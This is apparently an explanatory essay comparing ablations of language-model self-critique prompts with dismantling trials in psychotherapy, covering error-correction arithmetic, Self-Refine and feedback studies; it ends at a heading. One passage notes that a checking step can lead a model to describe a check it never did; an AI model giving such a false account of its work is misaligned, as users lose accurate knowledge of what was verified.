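# Does the structure of a self-critique prompt matter, or only that the model reflects?

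## Self-critique prompts, ablations and dismantling trials

A self-critique prompt instructs a language model to examine its own answer before giving a final one. The shortest are generic reflection prompts, such as "reconsider your answer", which name no steps. A structured scaffold lists named steps for the model to carry out. Developers who write scaffolds usually assume that the steps have an effect that a generic prompt would not. They may be right, but a scaffold also makes the model write more text and suggests more strongly that the answer contains a mistake. An improvement could come from the steps, the extra text or the stronger suggestion of a mistake.

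Psychotherapy researchers have worked on a similar question for decades. Patients often improve, but a course of therapy has many parts, and the improvement alone does not show which of them helped. So researchers tested the parts separately, and a developer can do the same with a prompt.

### One question under two prompts

In an invented example, a user asks whether Rome or New York is farther north. The model first answers New York because its winters are much colder, but Rome is farther north.

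Under the generic reflection prompt "Reconsider your answer", the model might reply that Rome lies slightly farther north, and that New York owes its cold winters to its climate and not to its latitude. Starting from the same first answer, a four-step scaffold might draw out something like this:

1. Restate the claim: New York lies farther north than Rome.
2. List reasons it may be wrong: cold winters are weak evidence of latitude, because winds and nearby seas also set the temperature. The two cities may also lie close to the same latitude.
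3. Check each: winter winds reach New York from a cold continent, so the winters prove little. Rome lies near 41.9 degrees north and New York near 40.7.
4. State confidence: the answer is Rome, with 95 percent confidence.

The scaffold's output reads better because it exposes the bad inference and ends with a number the user can act on. But both versions arrive at Rome, so comparing them doesn't show whether the listing and checking found the error or any second look would have. No one checked the latitudes in the third step against an outside source, and they came from the same model that had just got the question wrong. If the first answer had been Rome, the second step would still have required reasons to doubt it, and the model would very likely have produced some.

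### Draft, critique and revision

A bare "reconsider" prompt and a scaffolded one both start the same loop. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide it into an initial response, feedback on that response, and a refined response that takes the feedback into account. The bare prompt lets the model skip the written feedback and go straight to a new answer, while the scaffold requires it to write the critique.

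*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error in an answer, locating it, and producing a corrected solution. The second and third steps of the four-step scaffold are for detecting and locating errors, but no step tells the model how to correct them.

The results of revision depend heavily on what information the model has. In intrinsic self-correction, it gets no outside information about whether its answer was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, specifies that this excludes retrieved documents, tool output and feedback from anyone who knows the answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) uses the same definition. In other cases the model revises with an error signal, which is outside information that an answer is wrong, such as a test that a computer program fails. The model then doesn't have to work out whether its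 answer is wrong, and only has to locate the error and fix it.

Experiments can include error signals without saying so. Some use the answer key to request revision only where the first answer was wrong. Kamoi and colleagues class these as unrealistic because nobody has the key in ordinary use. They also object to designs in which the model may search the web during revision but not during its first attempt. The search could have improved the first answer directly, so these designs credit the critique with gains that came from the search.

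### What a second pass does to accuracy

Revision can keep a right answer right, break it, repair a wrong answer, or leave it wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, sorted second passes in this way, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Zhang keep the same ledger under other names. Two rates summarise it. The error introduction rate, *e*, is the share of right first answers that become wrong after revision. The error correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong first answers that become right. If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

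new accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

The first term counts the right answers that survive, the second the wrong answers that revision repairs. Subtracting *A* gives the change, (1 − *A*)*c* − *Ae*, and this is positive only if

*c*/*e* > *A*/(1 − *A*)

This bookkeeping holds exactly for any set of questions on which someone has scored every answer before and after revision, but it is not a theory of how models revise.

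Revision can lower accuracy even when a model repairs wrong answers at three times the rate it breaks right ones. Suppose a model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, then breaks 5 percent of its right answers and repairs 15 percent of its wrong ones when it revises. It breaks 40 answers and repairs 30, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Because the model starts with four right answers for every wrong one, revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate, *c*, is more than four times the break rate, *e*. The following table keeps *e* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.15 and varies only the accuracy of the first answers.

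| First accuracy | Ratio *c*/*e* needed to break even | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.91 |

So the same revising behaviour helps a weak model and harms a strong one. Reitich points out that at 95 percent accuracy, no correction rate can offset an error introduction rate *e* above 1/19 (about 5.3 percent), because the rate needed would exceed 100 percent. If an outside signal reliably marks which answers are right and the procedure leaves those answers alone, *e* is zero and accuracy cannot fall.

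Under the formula, when first accuracy is 0.80, cutting the error introduction rate (*e*) by one percentage point raises final accuracy as much as raising the error correction rate (*c*) by four. A step that only stops the model from abandoning correct answers could therefore help more than one that finds a few extra mistakes. Two prompts can also have the same final accuracy while changing very different numbers of answers. Out of 1,000 answers, a prompt with *e* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.04 breaks 8 and repairs 8, while a prompt with *e* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.40 breaks 80 and repairs 80. Accuracy stays at 0.80 in both cases, so an experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the prompts were interchangeable.

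If *c* and *e* stay constant from round to round, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, repeating the loop moves accuracy towards *c*/(*c* + *e*), whatever the starting accuracy. That limit is 0.75 in the worked case, so a model that starts at 0.60 improves and one that starts at 0.80 gets worse.

These rates apply to a particular combination of model, prompt and question set, so a rate measured on arithmetic may not hold for law. They also depend on the scoring. If the scoring program cannot parse the first answer, it marks that answer wrong, and a revision that only fixes the format then counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* treats such cases separately for that reason. A scaffold that ends in a fixed answer line could easily raise its measured correction rate this way without improving the reasoning.

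### Taking a treatment apart

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed. The clinical version is the dismantling trial, a randomised trial that compares a full therapy with a version that lacks one or more components. An additive trial compares a therapy with the same therapy plus one component.

Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, illustrate dismantling with Jacobson and colleagues' trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on patients' thoughts and habits. The trial compared three groups of 50 patients with depression. The first got the full therapy, the second got everything except the work on deep-seated beliefs, and the third got only behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out worthwhile activities.

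Such trials address a dispute about whether therapy works mainly through specific ingredients or common factors. A specific ingredient is a component that, according to the treatment's own theory, produces its effect. Cognitive restructuring (learning to question one's negative thoughts) is one such ingredient in cognitive behavioural therapy. Common factors are features shared by all credible therapies. Cuijpers (2019) gives as examples the alliance between patient and therapist, the patient's expectations, and a rationale that explains the problem and what to do about it. If common factors produce nearly all of the benefit, removing one specific ingredient should reduce it only slightly, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret the trials.

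The concepts carry over to prompts fairly well:

| In therapy | In prompting |
|---|---|
| A patient who enters the trial | A question together with the model's first answer |
| The full treatment package | A structured scaffold with all its steps |
| A specific ingredient | One named step, such as "list reasons it may be wrong" |
| Common factors | What all self-critique prompts share: a second look, and a hint that the answer may be wrong |
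| A dismantling trial | An ablation that removes one step from a scaffold |
| An additive trial | A comparison of a prompt with the same prompt plus one step |

Ablations of self-critique prompts share some of the problems of dismantling trials. All three of Jacobson's groups received behavioural activation, so the trial could not measure what activation itself contributed, only what the other components added to it. An ablation of the four-step scaffold has the same limit, since it shows only what a step adds alongside the other three. It also has a worse problem, because removing one step can disable another. If a developer deletes "list reasons it may be wrong", the next step, "check each", has nothing to check.

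Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, observe that dismantling trials have no group that receives common factors alone. A finding of no difference is therefore ambiguous, because the shorter treatment still contains specific ingredients that may be enough to produce the effect. Prompts offer a cleaner test in this respect, since a generic reflection prompt comes close to being the missing group.

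### Where the comparison with therapy fails

An experimenter can save a model's first answer and have the model revise it under every version of a prompt, starting from the same state thousands of times. Clinicians can't return a patient to the first day of a depression to try the other treatment, so they must compare groups of different people. The trials Bell and colleagues gathered had on average 23 participants in each condition, but they estimated that detecting a plausible effect would take more than 250. Prompt experiments can avoid this shortage through reruns, but they can still test too few questions, since a thousand reruns of the Rome question only reduce the noise in the result for that question.

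The comparison with psychotherapy also has a gap where the relationship between patient and therapist would be. Giotakos (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, gives a standard account of that alliance as agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond between the two people. A prompt assigns a task, but the model has no evident counterpart to the bond or to a patient's hope of getting better. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) does use a medical analogy, in which the model is the patient, the critic is the doctor and the revision is the treatment. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model is both patient and doctor. So if all self-critique prompts turn out to work equally well, the explanation will have to differ from the one therapists give, and is more likely to be extra text and extra computation than rapport.

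Another difference gets less attention but probably matters more. Therapy trials recruit people who have a disorder, whereas a self-critique prompt is applied to every answer, and most of a capable model's answers are already correct. The break-even condition, which has no close equivalent in a therapy trial, therefore matters a great deal for prompts.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A scaffold might improve one of these outcomes without changing the others, so they should be considered separately. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten of those answers are correct. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions and always states 50 percent confidence is well calibrated, but its answers are useless. If a model is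 right nine times in ten but always states 60 percent confidence, it is accurate but badly calibrated. The fourth step of the scaffold could therefore be worth including for its effect on calibration, even if it doesn't change any answers.

A model is honest if its statements fairly represent the information it has and what it has done, so an honest answer can still be wrong. In the example, a model that sincerely mistook the latitudes would be inaccurate but not dishonest. If it wrote "I looked this up in an atlas" without having access to one, it would be giving a false account of its work even if Rome was the right answer. Scaffolds carry some risk of this, because an instruction to check each reason can lead a model to describe a check whether or not it did one.

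There are three competing explanations for any benefit from self-critique prompts. The first is that specific steps produce the benefit, so a prompt without its active step would do measurably worse. The second is that any structured prompt to reflect works, and the choice of steps hardly matters as long as the model reviews its answer in some orderly way. The third is that the benefit comes from another attempt at the question, or from an error signal received along the way, and the critique itself contributes little.

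## What dismantling trials found in psychotherapy

In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig conjectured that very different psychotherapies help patients about equally, and that they work through features they share, whatever their founders believe. Psychologists still call the claim of equal outcomes the Dodo bird verdict, because Rosenzweig took his motto from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Dodo declares everyone a winner after a race. The claim was not widely debated until 1975, when Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed trials that compared therapies and found few significant differences between them.

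Equal outcomes do not prove Rosenzweig's explanation. In *From Therapeutic Factors to Mechanisms of Change in the Creative Arts Therapies*, de Witte, Orkibi and colleagues (2021) list two other possible explanations: the trials may be too small or too badly designed to detect a difference, or different therapies may reach similar results by different routes. Dismantling trials test Rosenzweig's explanation more directly, because all patients get much the same therapy, except that some do not get the component under test.

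### Treating depression without the cognitive work

Cognitive therapy is based on the theory that distorted beliefs keep patients depressed, so correcting those beliefs should be what makes patients better. Jacobson and colleagues tested this in 1996 with the three groups of 50 outpatients described above. The group that skipped the work on deep-seated beliefs still learned to notice and dispute automatic thoughts, the fleeting self-critical judgements that accompany a low mood. The same four experienced cognitive therapists treated all three groups.

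The full therapy did no better than either shorter version, at the end of treatment or six months later. A two-year follow-up found no difference in relapse either. The therapists favoured the full therapy, so their enthusiasm can't explain why the shorter versions did as well. Activation alone changed patients' negative thinking as much as the full therapy, which is a problem for a theory that credits the cognitive work with that change.

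With 50 patients per group, Jacobson's team could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the COBRA trial (2016), Richards and colleagues gave 440 adults with depression either behavioural activation or full cognitive behavioural therapy. They decided beforehand that activation would count as no worse if it fell short by less than 1.9 points on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27. After a year the two groups differed by 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.5. So the cognitive work adds little or nothing for the average patient who already gets activation. Neither trial shows whether activation has an effect of its own.

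### Writing about a trauma, with and without questioning it

Resick and colleagues (2008) tested the parts of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients write a detailed account of the trauma and read it back, and learn to question the beliefs it left them with, such as the belief that they were to blame. The researchers randomised 150 women who had survived interpersonal violence to the full therapy, the cognitive work alone, or the written account alone. All three groups had two hours of therapy a week for six weeks.

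Women in every group improved substantially in both trauma symptoms and depression. Over the course of treatment, those who did only the cognitive work improved more than those who only wrote accounts, and the full package had no clear advantage over the cognitive work alone, so the writing was the part patients could most easily do without. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the writers' improvement came from writing rather than from time or twelve hours with an attentive therapist.

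This is the closest parallel in therapy to asking whether a model needs to question its answer or only write more about it, and on Resick's evidence the questioning matters. But in a later trial, Sloan and colleagues (2018) assigned 126 adults with the same disorder to either five sessions of structured writing or twelve sessions of cognitive processing therapy, and the writing proved no worse. The two trials used different writing protocols, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but writing can evidently be enough when its instructions are good.

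### Pooled results and the shortage of patients

To combine trials that use different questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. By convention, a standardised difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is moderate.

Ahn and Wampold (2001) pooled 27 component studies. The average difference was 0.20 in favour of the treatments that *lacked* the component, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results varied between studies no more than chance would predict, so they saw no sign that some components mattered while others did not. They concluded that the components theorists regard as important are not responsible for the benefits of therapy.

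Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013) analysed 66 studies, treating dismantling and additive trials separately. Removing a component made no significant difference. Adding one produced a small benefit, about 0.14 at the end of treatment and 0.28 at follow-up, but only on the problem the treatment targeted. The results may differ because researchers who extend a therapy add something it lacks, whereas researchers who cut one may remove something the remaining parts also supply. An added component also usually means more treatment, which could explain some of the gain.

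Cuijpers and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion in a 2019 review of component studies of adult depression. Only one of the 16 trials they found was large enough to detect a small effect, and in that trial, training in emotion regulation improved cognitive behavioural therapy. None of the others could reliably detect an effect below 0.55.

The arithmetic behind that figure is simple. For two groups of *n* patients each, the smallest standardised difference that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

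*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

With 23 patients per group, the average Bell's team found, the smallest effect a trial can detect with 80% power is *d* = 0.83. With 50 per group, as in Jacobson's trial, it is 0.56. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390 patients per group.

These are very large effects to expect from one component. Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* that online cognitive behavioural therapy *as a whole* beats a waiting list by 2.6 points on the PHQ-9, or about 0.43 standard deviations. A trial with 50 patients per group would detect a difference that large only about 57 percent of the time, and a component responsible for half of it only about 19 percent of the time. A few such trials without significant differences therefore provide little evidence about whether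 the components work. Pooling them helps, but the trials removed very different components from very different treatments, so the average effect does not describe any particular component.

### Estimating each component from many trials

A component network meta-analysis compensates for the shortage of dismantling trials by using trials designed for other purposes. Suppose a course with activation and thought work beats a placebo programme by 3 points in one trial, and a course with thought work alone beats a similar placebo by 1 point in another. The difference gives activation a value of 2 points, although no one compared the two courses directly. The statistical model does this across all the trials at once and estimates one value for each component. Papola and Patel (2025), in *Towards person-centered care in global mental health*, recommend the method partly because nearly all trials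 of psychosocial treatments compare a whole package with an inactive control, and few researchers run dismantling studies.

Furukawa and colleagues applied it to 76 trials of online therapy, with individual records for 11,704 participants and summary results for another 6,474. They broke the treatments and control conditions down into 17 components. Online therapy suits this kind of analysis because every user of a program gets the same material, whereas a therapist working in person may skip a technique or add another.

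Adding behavioural activation to a treatment lowered PHQ-9 scores by a further 1.83 points (95 percent credible interval 0.80 to 2.90), or about 0.31 standard deviations. Cognitive restructuring had no clear effect. Relaxation seemed to do harm, raising scores by 1.20 points (0.17 to 2.27). All non-specific effects combined, including the placebo effect and the common factors, lowered scores by an estimated 1.41 points (0.30 to 2.52). So the largest well-supported specific effect and the combined non-specific effect were similar in size.

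The result for activation agrees with an earlier review of dismantling studies, cited by Furukawa's team, that estimated an added effect of 0.46 for activation and only 0.06 for cognitive restructuring. The relaxation finding also has some support, since a similar analysis of therapy for panic disorder found muscle relaxation harmful. Furukawa's team suggests that relaxation may work against activation, or may feel unpleasant to people who are already flat and under-aroused. They also considered whether relaxation looked harmful only because it tends to appear in overcrowded programs, but the estimate barely changed when they left out programs that taught more than four skills.

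A weakness of the subtraction is that it assumes a component adds the same benefit whatever else the treatment contains, so that activation adds as much to a five-skill course as to one with no other skills. The researchers looked for interactions between components and found none that changed the results, but they say they may have had too little data to detect them. Another team's network analysis, mostly of face-to-face therapy, found no specific effect for any component.

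### Randomising the components themselves

A factorial trial tests several components at once by deciding separately whether each participant gets each component. Every comparison then uses the whole sample. If 800 people enter, about 400 get relaxation and 400 do not, and of the same 800, about 400 get activation and 400 do not. Watkins and Newbold argued for the design because it uses participants efficiently and can detect interactions between components that a standard trial would miss.

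Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, randomly assigned 767 adults with depression to receive or not receive each of seven components of an online course: activity scheduling, functional analysis (working out what sets off a behaviour and what keeps it going), thought challenging, relaxation, concreteness training, absorption and self-compassion. On average, participants' PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 7.79 points during treatment, but six of the seven components made no detectable difference. Absorption, which trains people to engage more directly with rewarding experiences, made no detectable difference at the end of treatment but lowered scores by 0.54 points six months later.

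Even that exception is doubtful. The researchers tested seven components at two points in time and used 90 percent confidence intervals. If none of the components had any effect, about 1.4 of the 14 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance, and one did. The large average improvement may not all be due to the treatment either, because some depressed people recover without it. Watkins and colleagues attribute the improvement to a mixture of such recovery, the expectation of getting better, and features that all the components share, such as structure and making active plans.

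Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues (2022) found even smaller effects in a Japanese trial, *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*. They randomised students whose symptoms fell short of a full depressive disorder to receive or not receive each of five skills. The trial was planned to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Students improved in every group, but no skill made a difference. The estimates ranged from 0.04 in favour of behavioural activation to 0.06 against assertiveness training.

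The team also measured whether students had acquired the skills. Only cognitive restructuring and assertiveness training improved the skill they were meant to teach. For these two, the trial is fair evidence that learning the skill did not relieve depression. The app may have failed to teach the other three skills, including activation. Students spent an average of 27 minutes on each component, and only 61 percent of those assigned all five finished the last.

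Three years later, members of the same research group reported nearly the opposite result. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) describes the RESiLIENT trial, which analysed 3,936 Japanese adults in twelve groups of about 328. Five groups learned a single skill, and four learned activation plus one other skill. The three control groups waited six weeks for treatment, read general health information, or only filled in the PHQ-9 every week. After six weeks, every skill and every combination had worked better than all three controls.

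The table gives the component estimates in standard deviations, where negative values mean improvement in depression. The network meta-analysis estimates were in PHQ-9 points, so they are divided by 6 here, the typical standard deviation that Furukawa's team used.

| Component | Network meta-analysis (2021) | Student trial (2022) | Seven-component trial (2023) | RESiLIENT (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
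| Behavioural activation | −0.31 | −0.04, unclear | no effect | −0.38 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.05, unclear | −0.02, unclear | no effect | −0.27 |
| Problem solving | −0.11, unclear | 0.03, unclear | not tested | −0.27 |
| Assertiveness or interpersonal skills | −0.09, unclear | 0.06, unclear | not tested | −0.24 |
| Behaviour therapy for insomnia | −0.30, unclear | not tested | not tested | −0.27 |
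| Relaxation | 0.20, harmful | not tested | no effect | not tested |
| Absorption | not tested | not tested | small benefit at six months only | not tested |

Behavioural activation has the best record, though two randomised trials found no benefit from it. The 2023 trial tested activity scheduling, its central technique. Cognitive restructuring, which gives cognitive therapy its name, helped only in RESiLIENT. The evidence against relaxation is weaker than it appears in the network analysis, because relaxation made no difference when Watkins's team randomised it directly.

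### Why removing a skill can change nothing

RESiLIENT also helps to explain the contradictions, because it tested skills both alone and in pairs. These are its approximate results for activation and problem solving, relative to the people who were waiting for treatment:

| | Without activation | With activation |
|---|---|---|
| Without problem solving | 0 | −0.65 |
| With problem solving | −0.52 | −0.67 |

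Problem solving alone had an effect of 0.52 compared with waiting, but adding it to activation increased the effect by only 0.02. The trial reported the average of these figures, 0.27, as the overall effect of problem solving. A researcher who ran only a dismantling trial, removing problem solving from the pair, would have measured the 0.02 and concluded that the skill was useless.

Much of the 0.52 did not come from problem solving itself. Compared with people who only filled in the weekly questionnaire, people who learned the same skill had an advantage of just 0.16. The researchers estimated that non-specific effects improved scores by 0.18 and that being on a waiting list worsened them by 0.17. Anyone who starts a program escapes the wait and gains some hope and attention, and learning a second skill can't provide those benefits again. People who learned two skills also had to fit both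 into the same six weeks. By week 26, they had a slight advantage of 0.08 over people who learned one.

Overlap of this kind could explain why the student trial found no effect. All the students had a lesson on stress and the cognitive behavioural model before the five skills were taught, and only one in sixteen of those assigned a given skill received none of the other four. The trial therefore measured mainly what a skill adds to an already fairly full package, as did the seven-component trial. Jacobson's trial can be read similarly. Cognitive work may help patients who get nothing else but add little once they have become more active. An ablation of a structured scaffold can mislead in the same way when two of the scaffold's steps catch the same mistakes.

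### Skills aimed at one symptom

The choice of outcome can also affect whether two modules appear to differ. *Digital behavior therapy for insomnia in the general population* (Sakata, Tajika and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,005 RESiLIENT participants who slept badly. After six weeks, the insomnia module had reduced insomnia by 0.26 standard deviations more than behavioural activation had, and the advantage was still 0.25 at week 26. On depression, the two modules were practically level (difference 0.05, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.20).

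The team found a specific effect on sleep, the symptom that the module targets. If they had measured only depression, they would have had another Dodo bird verdict. Bell's additive trials also showed gains only on the targeted problem. The insomnia analysis is exploratory, and the trial did not recruit people for their sleep problems, so the analysis needs repeating. But both groups used the same app for the same six weeks, so the difference is hard to attribute to attention or to the novelty of a program.

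Kyoto University also announced in 2026 that the smartphone therapy prevented new cases of major depression over a year among people with milder symptoms. This is evidence for the treatment as a whole more than for any one skill.

### The contextual model

Bruce Wampold, who carried out the 2001 meta-analysis with Ahn, has developed the common-factors position furthest. He contrasts his contextual model with the medical model, in which a technique acts on a disorder much as a drug does and the relationship with the therapist matters much less. In the contextual model, a treatment works when the patient accepts its rationale, the therapist believes in it, the patient trusts the therapist's understanding and expertise, and the two of them do something that leads to a healthy change.

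In this model, the common factors still depend on some credible technique, though not on any particular one, as Blease and Kelley (2018) explain in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*. Without a treatment, the patient has nothing to expect results from, and the patient and therapist have no task to agree on. On this view, a therapist who offered only warmth would do worse than one who also taught a method, but swapping one credible method for another would make little difference to the outcome.

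The contextual model predicts what happened in many dismantling trials. Jacobson's patients who received only behavioural activation still had a committed therapist, an explanation of their depression and a plan for the week. The model gives no reason to expect them to do worse without the cognitive work, and they didn't. It is also consistent with the finding that removing a component changes nothing, while having no treatment leaves patients worse off.

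Its supporters also point to estimates, compiled by Laska, Gurman and Wampold (2014), of how much of the variation in patients' outcomes is associated with each factor. The estimates were 11.5 percent for agreement on goals, 9 percent for empathy, 7.5 percent for the alliance and under 1 percent for differences between treatments. A standardised difference of 0.2 between two equal groups corresponds to almost exactly 1 percent of the variation, so a figure under 1 percent can still reflect a small effect. Most component trials had too few patients to detect effects of that size.

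### What the critics dispute

The percentages also mix two kinds of study. Researchers can randomly assign patients to a treatment but not to a good alliance, so the figures for alliance and empathy come from correlations. DeRubeis and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the cause may run the other way, with patients who start to feel better early on coming to like and trust their therapist. In that case the alliance would predict recovery without causing much of it. Blease and Kelley, who are sympathetic to common factors, give the same general warning about correlation. Specific and common factors also depend on each other. A technique may work because the patient trusts the therapist, as de Witte and colleagues note, and then no percentage can properly separate their effects.

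In later work (2014), DeRubeis's group argued that the mix of patients can hide the effect of good technique. Some patients recover whatever the therapist does, and some don't recover even with excellent treatment. The quality of treatment makes a difference only for the patients in between, so a trial that averages over everyone dilutes its effect. The statistical argument is sound, but the same patients also dilute the measured effect of a good alliance.

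Other critics object to averaging over disorders. Exposure to feared situations might be essential for a phobia and irrelevant to depression, so pooling the two in a meta-analysis could make technique seem hardly to matter. Siev and Chambless (2007) therefore compared cognitive therapy with relaxation separately for two anxiety disorders. The treatments did equally well for generalised anxiety, but cognitive therapy was better for panic disorder. A specific ingredient should produce this kind of difference. It is hard to explain with the contextual model, because relaxation is also a credible treatment with its own rationale.

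Wampold and colleagues replied that the panic result depended on a single 1994 trial with an unusually large effect of 1.02, and that the difference was no longer significant without it. They were right that the result was fragile, but losing significance after dropping a trial from such a small set is weak evidence that the treatments are equal, and the critics' general case does not depend on panic disorder. The insomnia result from RESiLIENT, which had far more patients, poses the same problem for the contextual model. A defender could answer that people who sleep badly find a program about sleep more convincing than one about planning enjoyable activities. Testing that would require a sham sleep program that participants found equally convincing, which RESiLIENT did not include.

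## The view that specific steps do the work

A named step could improve on a bare "reconsider your answer" in four ways, which the question about Rome and New York can illustrate.

A step in a self-critique prompt can add information. If the question compares the latitudes of cities, for example, a developer can add "cold winters are weak evidence of latitude" to the prompt, which gives the model a fact that its draft ignored. A step can also direct attention to one type of error, for example by having the model look only for irrelevant evidence in its draft. It can separate the check from the draft by asking for each city's latitude in a new conversation that doesn't include the first answer. And it can prevent revision unless the model has found a definite fault.

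In the break-even formula, the first three should mainly raise the error correction rate, *c*, and blocking revision should mainly lower the error introduction rate, *e*. The view would hold even if only one of a scaffold's four steps had an effect.

### Specific, generic and no feedback

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early ablation. One model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The feedback prompt contains worked examples of criticism that points to particular phrases in a draft and proposes a concrete change. For the ablation, the team replaced this specific feedback with generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or had the model rewrite with no feedback. The models were ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, which are now out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

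| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The code score is the percentage of programs that the model optimised. The other two tasks have no automatic measure, so the team used the preferences of human judges and GPT-4.

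Specific feedback scored highest on all three tasks, but it was far ahead only on sentiment reversal. Generic feedback came within 1.5 points of it on code and 2.4 on acronyms, where generic feedback gained 6.0 points over no feedback and specific feedback gained 8.4. The paper's discussion makes this easy to miss because it describes a fall from 56.4 to 48.0 on acronyms "without actionable feedback", when 48.0 is the score with no feedback at all.

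The full method barely improved maths scores, raising ChatGPT's from 74.8 to 75.0 percent and GPT-4's from 92.9 to 93.1. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Asking for specific criticism therefore helps little when the model can't detect the mistake.

### Information that belonged in the first prompt

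Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that some of these gains came more from fuller instructions than from the model correcting its mistakes. They retested another *Self-Refine* task, in which the model writes a text that must include 20 to 30 given concepts. In their view, the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt had.

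| Run | Score of first answer | Score after self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Madaan's team | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Rerun by Huang's team with the same prompts | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Rerun with a clearer first prompt | 81.8 | 75.1 |

With the clearer prompt, a single model call scored higher than self-correction, which used seven calls. Adding self-correction afterwards lowered the score by 6.7 points.

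The objection is convincing for constrained writing. The critique added information, but the developer could have supplied it at the start for less money and with a better result. The retest doesn't directly undermine the ablation, which didn't include constrained writing, but the same problem could have affected the three tasks that were ablated. The worked examples in the specific feedback prompt also show the model what a good program or acronym looks like, while a generic remark doesn't. To rule out this problem, someone would have to put the same examples in the first prompt.

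Toxtli and Li (2026), in *Supervisory Control Theory for LLM Revision*, avoided this difficulty by holding the information constant. They had a model revise machine-learning papers using the same reviews, either with a structured prompt based on a theory of how people supervise automated systems or with two ordinary rounds of refinement. The structured prompt produced revisions closer to those the papers' authors actually made, with medium to large effects. But a language model judging the quality of the revisions rated all the versions as practically equal, so it is unclear whether the structure improved them.

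Some information can't go in the first prompt because it depends on what the model has just got wrong. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) compared such information with plain advice to check. The researchers picked eight levels of puzzle games on which one attempt had gone far worse than another. In six of them, the model had found a useful rule and then misread evidence already in its own tool output. The researchers went back to the point of error and sampled new replies with the request unchanged, with five added sentences of advice to check, and with a computed note stating the missed fact. The note, unlike the advice, made the model more likely to take the same next step as a successful attempt.

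This is good evidence that added information helps, and it counts against steps that only urge care. But even the notes had a limited effect. Over 975 complete games in each condition, a package that included them moved the average score from 18.84 to 19.19, which is no detectable gain given the standard error of 0.67. More information can also do harm. When Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them working alone and 100 when it also received material written by another model.

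### How far good feedback goes

If specific criticism is what helps, a model that receives excellent criticism should fix nearly all its mistakes. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, a second model, which had the correct answer and any available full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

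Every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percent short on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options in successive rounds, even though simple elimination would have led them to the right one. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to use clear feedback, not because the feedback was faulty. The team ruled out overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter as causes but did not find the actual cause.

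This limits what a scaffold can achieve, because a model that can't fully use criticism from a source that knows the answer is unlikely to get more out of its own. But the study also contains some of the best evidence that the content of feedback matters. It compared detailed feedback with a bare message that the answer was wrong, using three Llama models. Both conditions gave the model an error signal and up to ten more attempts, so those can't explain the difference in results. With detailed feedback, the models scored 27 to 33 points higher on AIME and 7 to 13 points higher on GPQA. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so 27 points is eight problems, but all three models did better with detailed feedback.

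The detailed feedback drew on the answer key, which a model doesn't have when it critiques its own work. So the result shows that specific criticism helps when it is correct, but not how often a model's own criticism would be correct.

### Looking for one type of error

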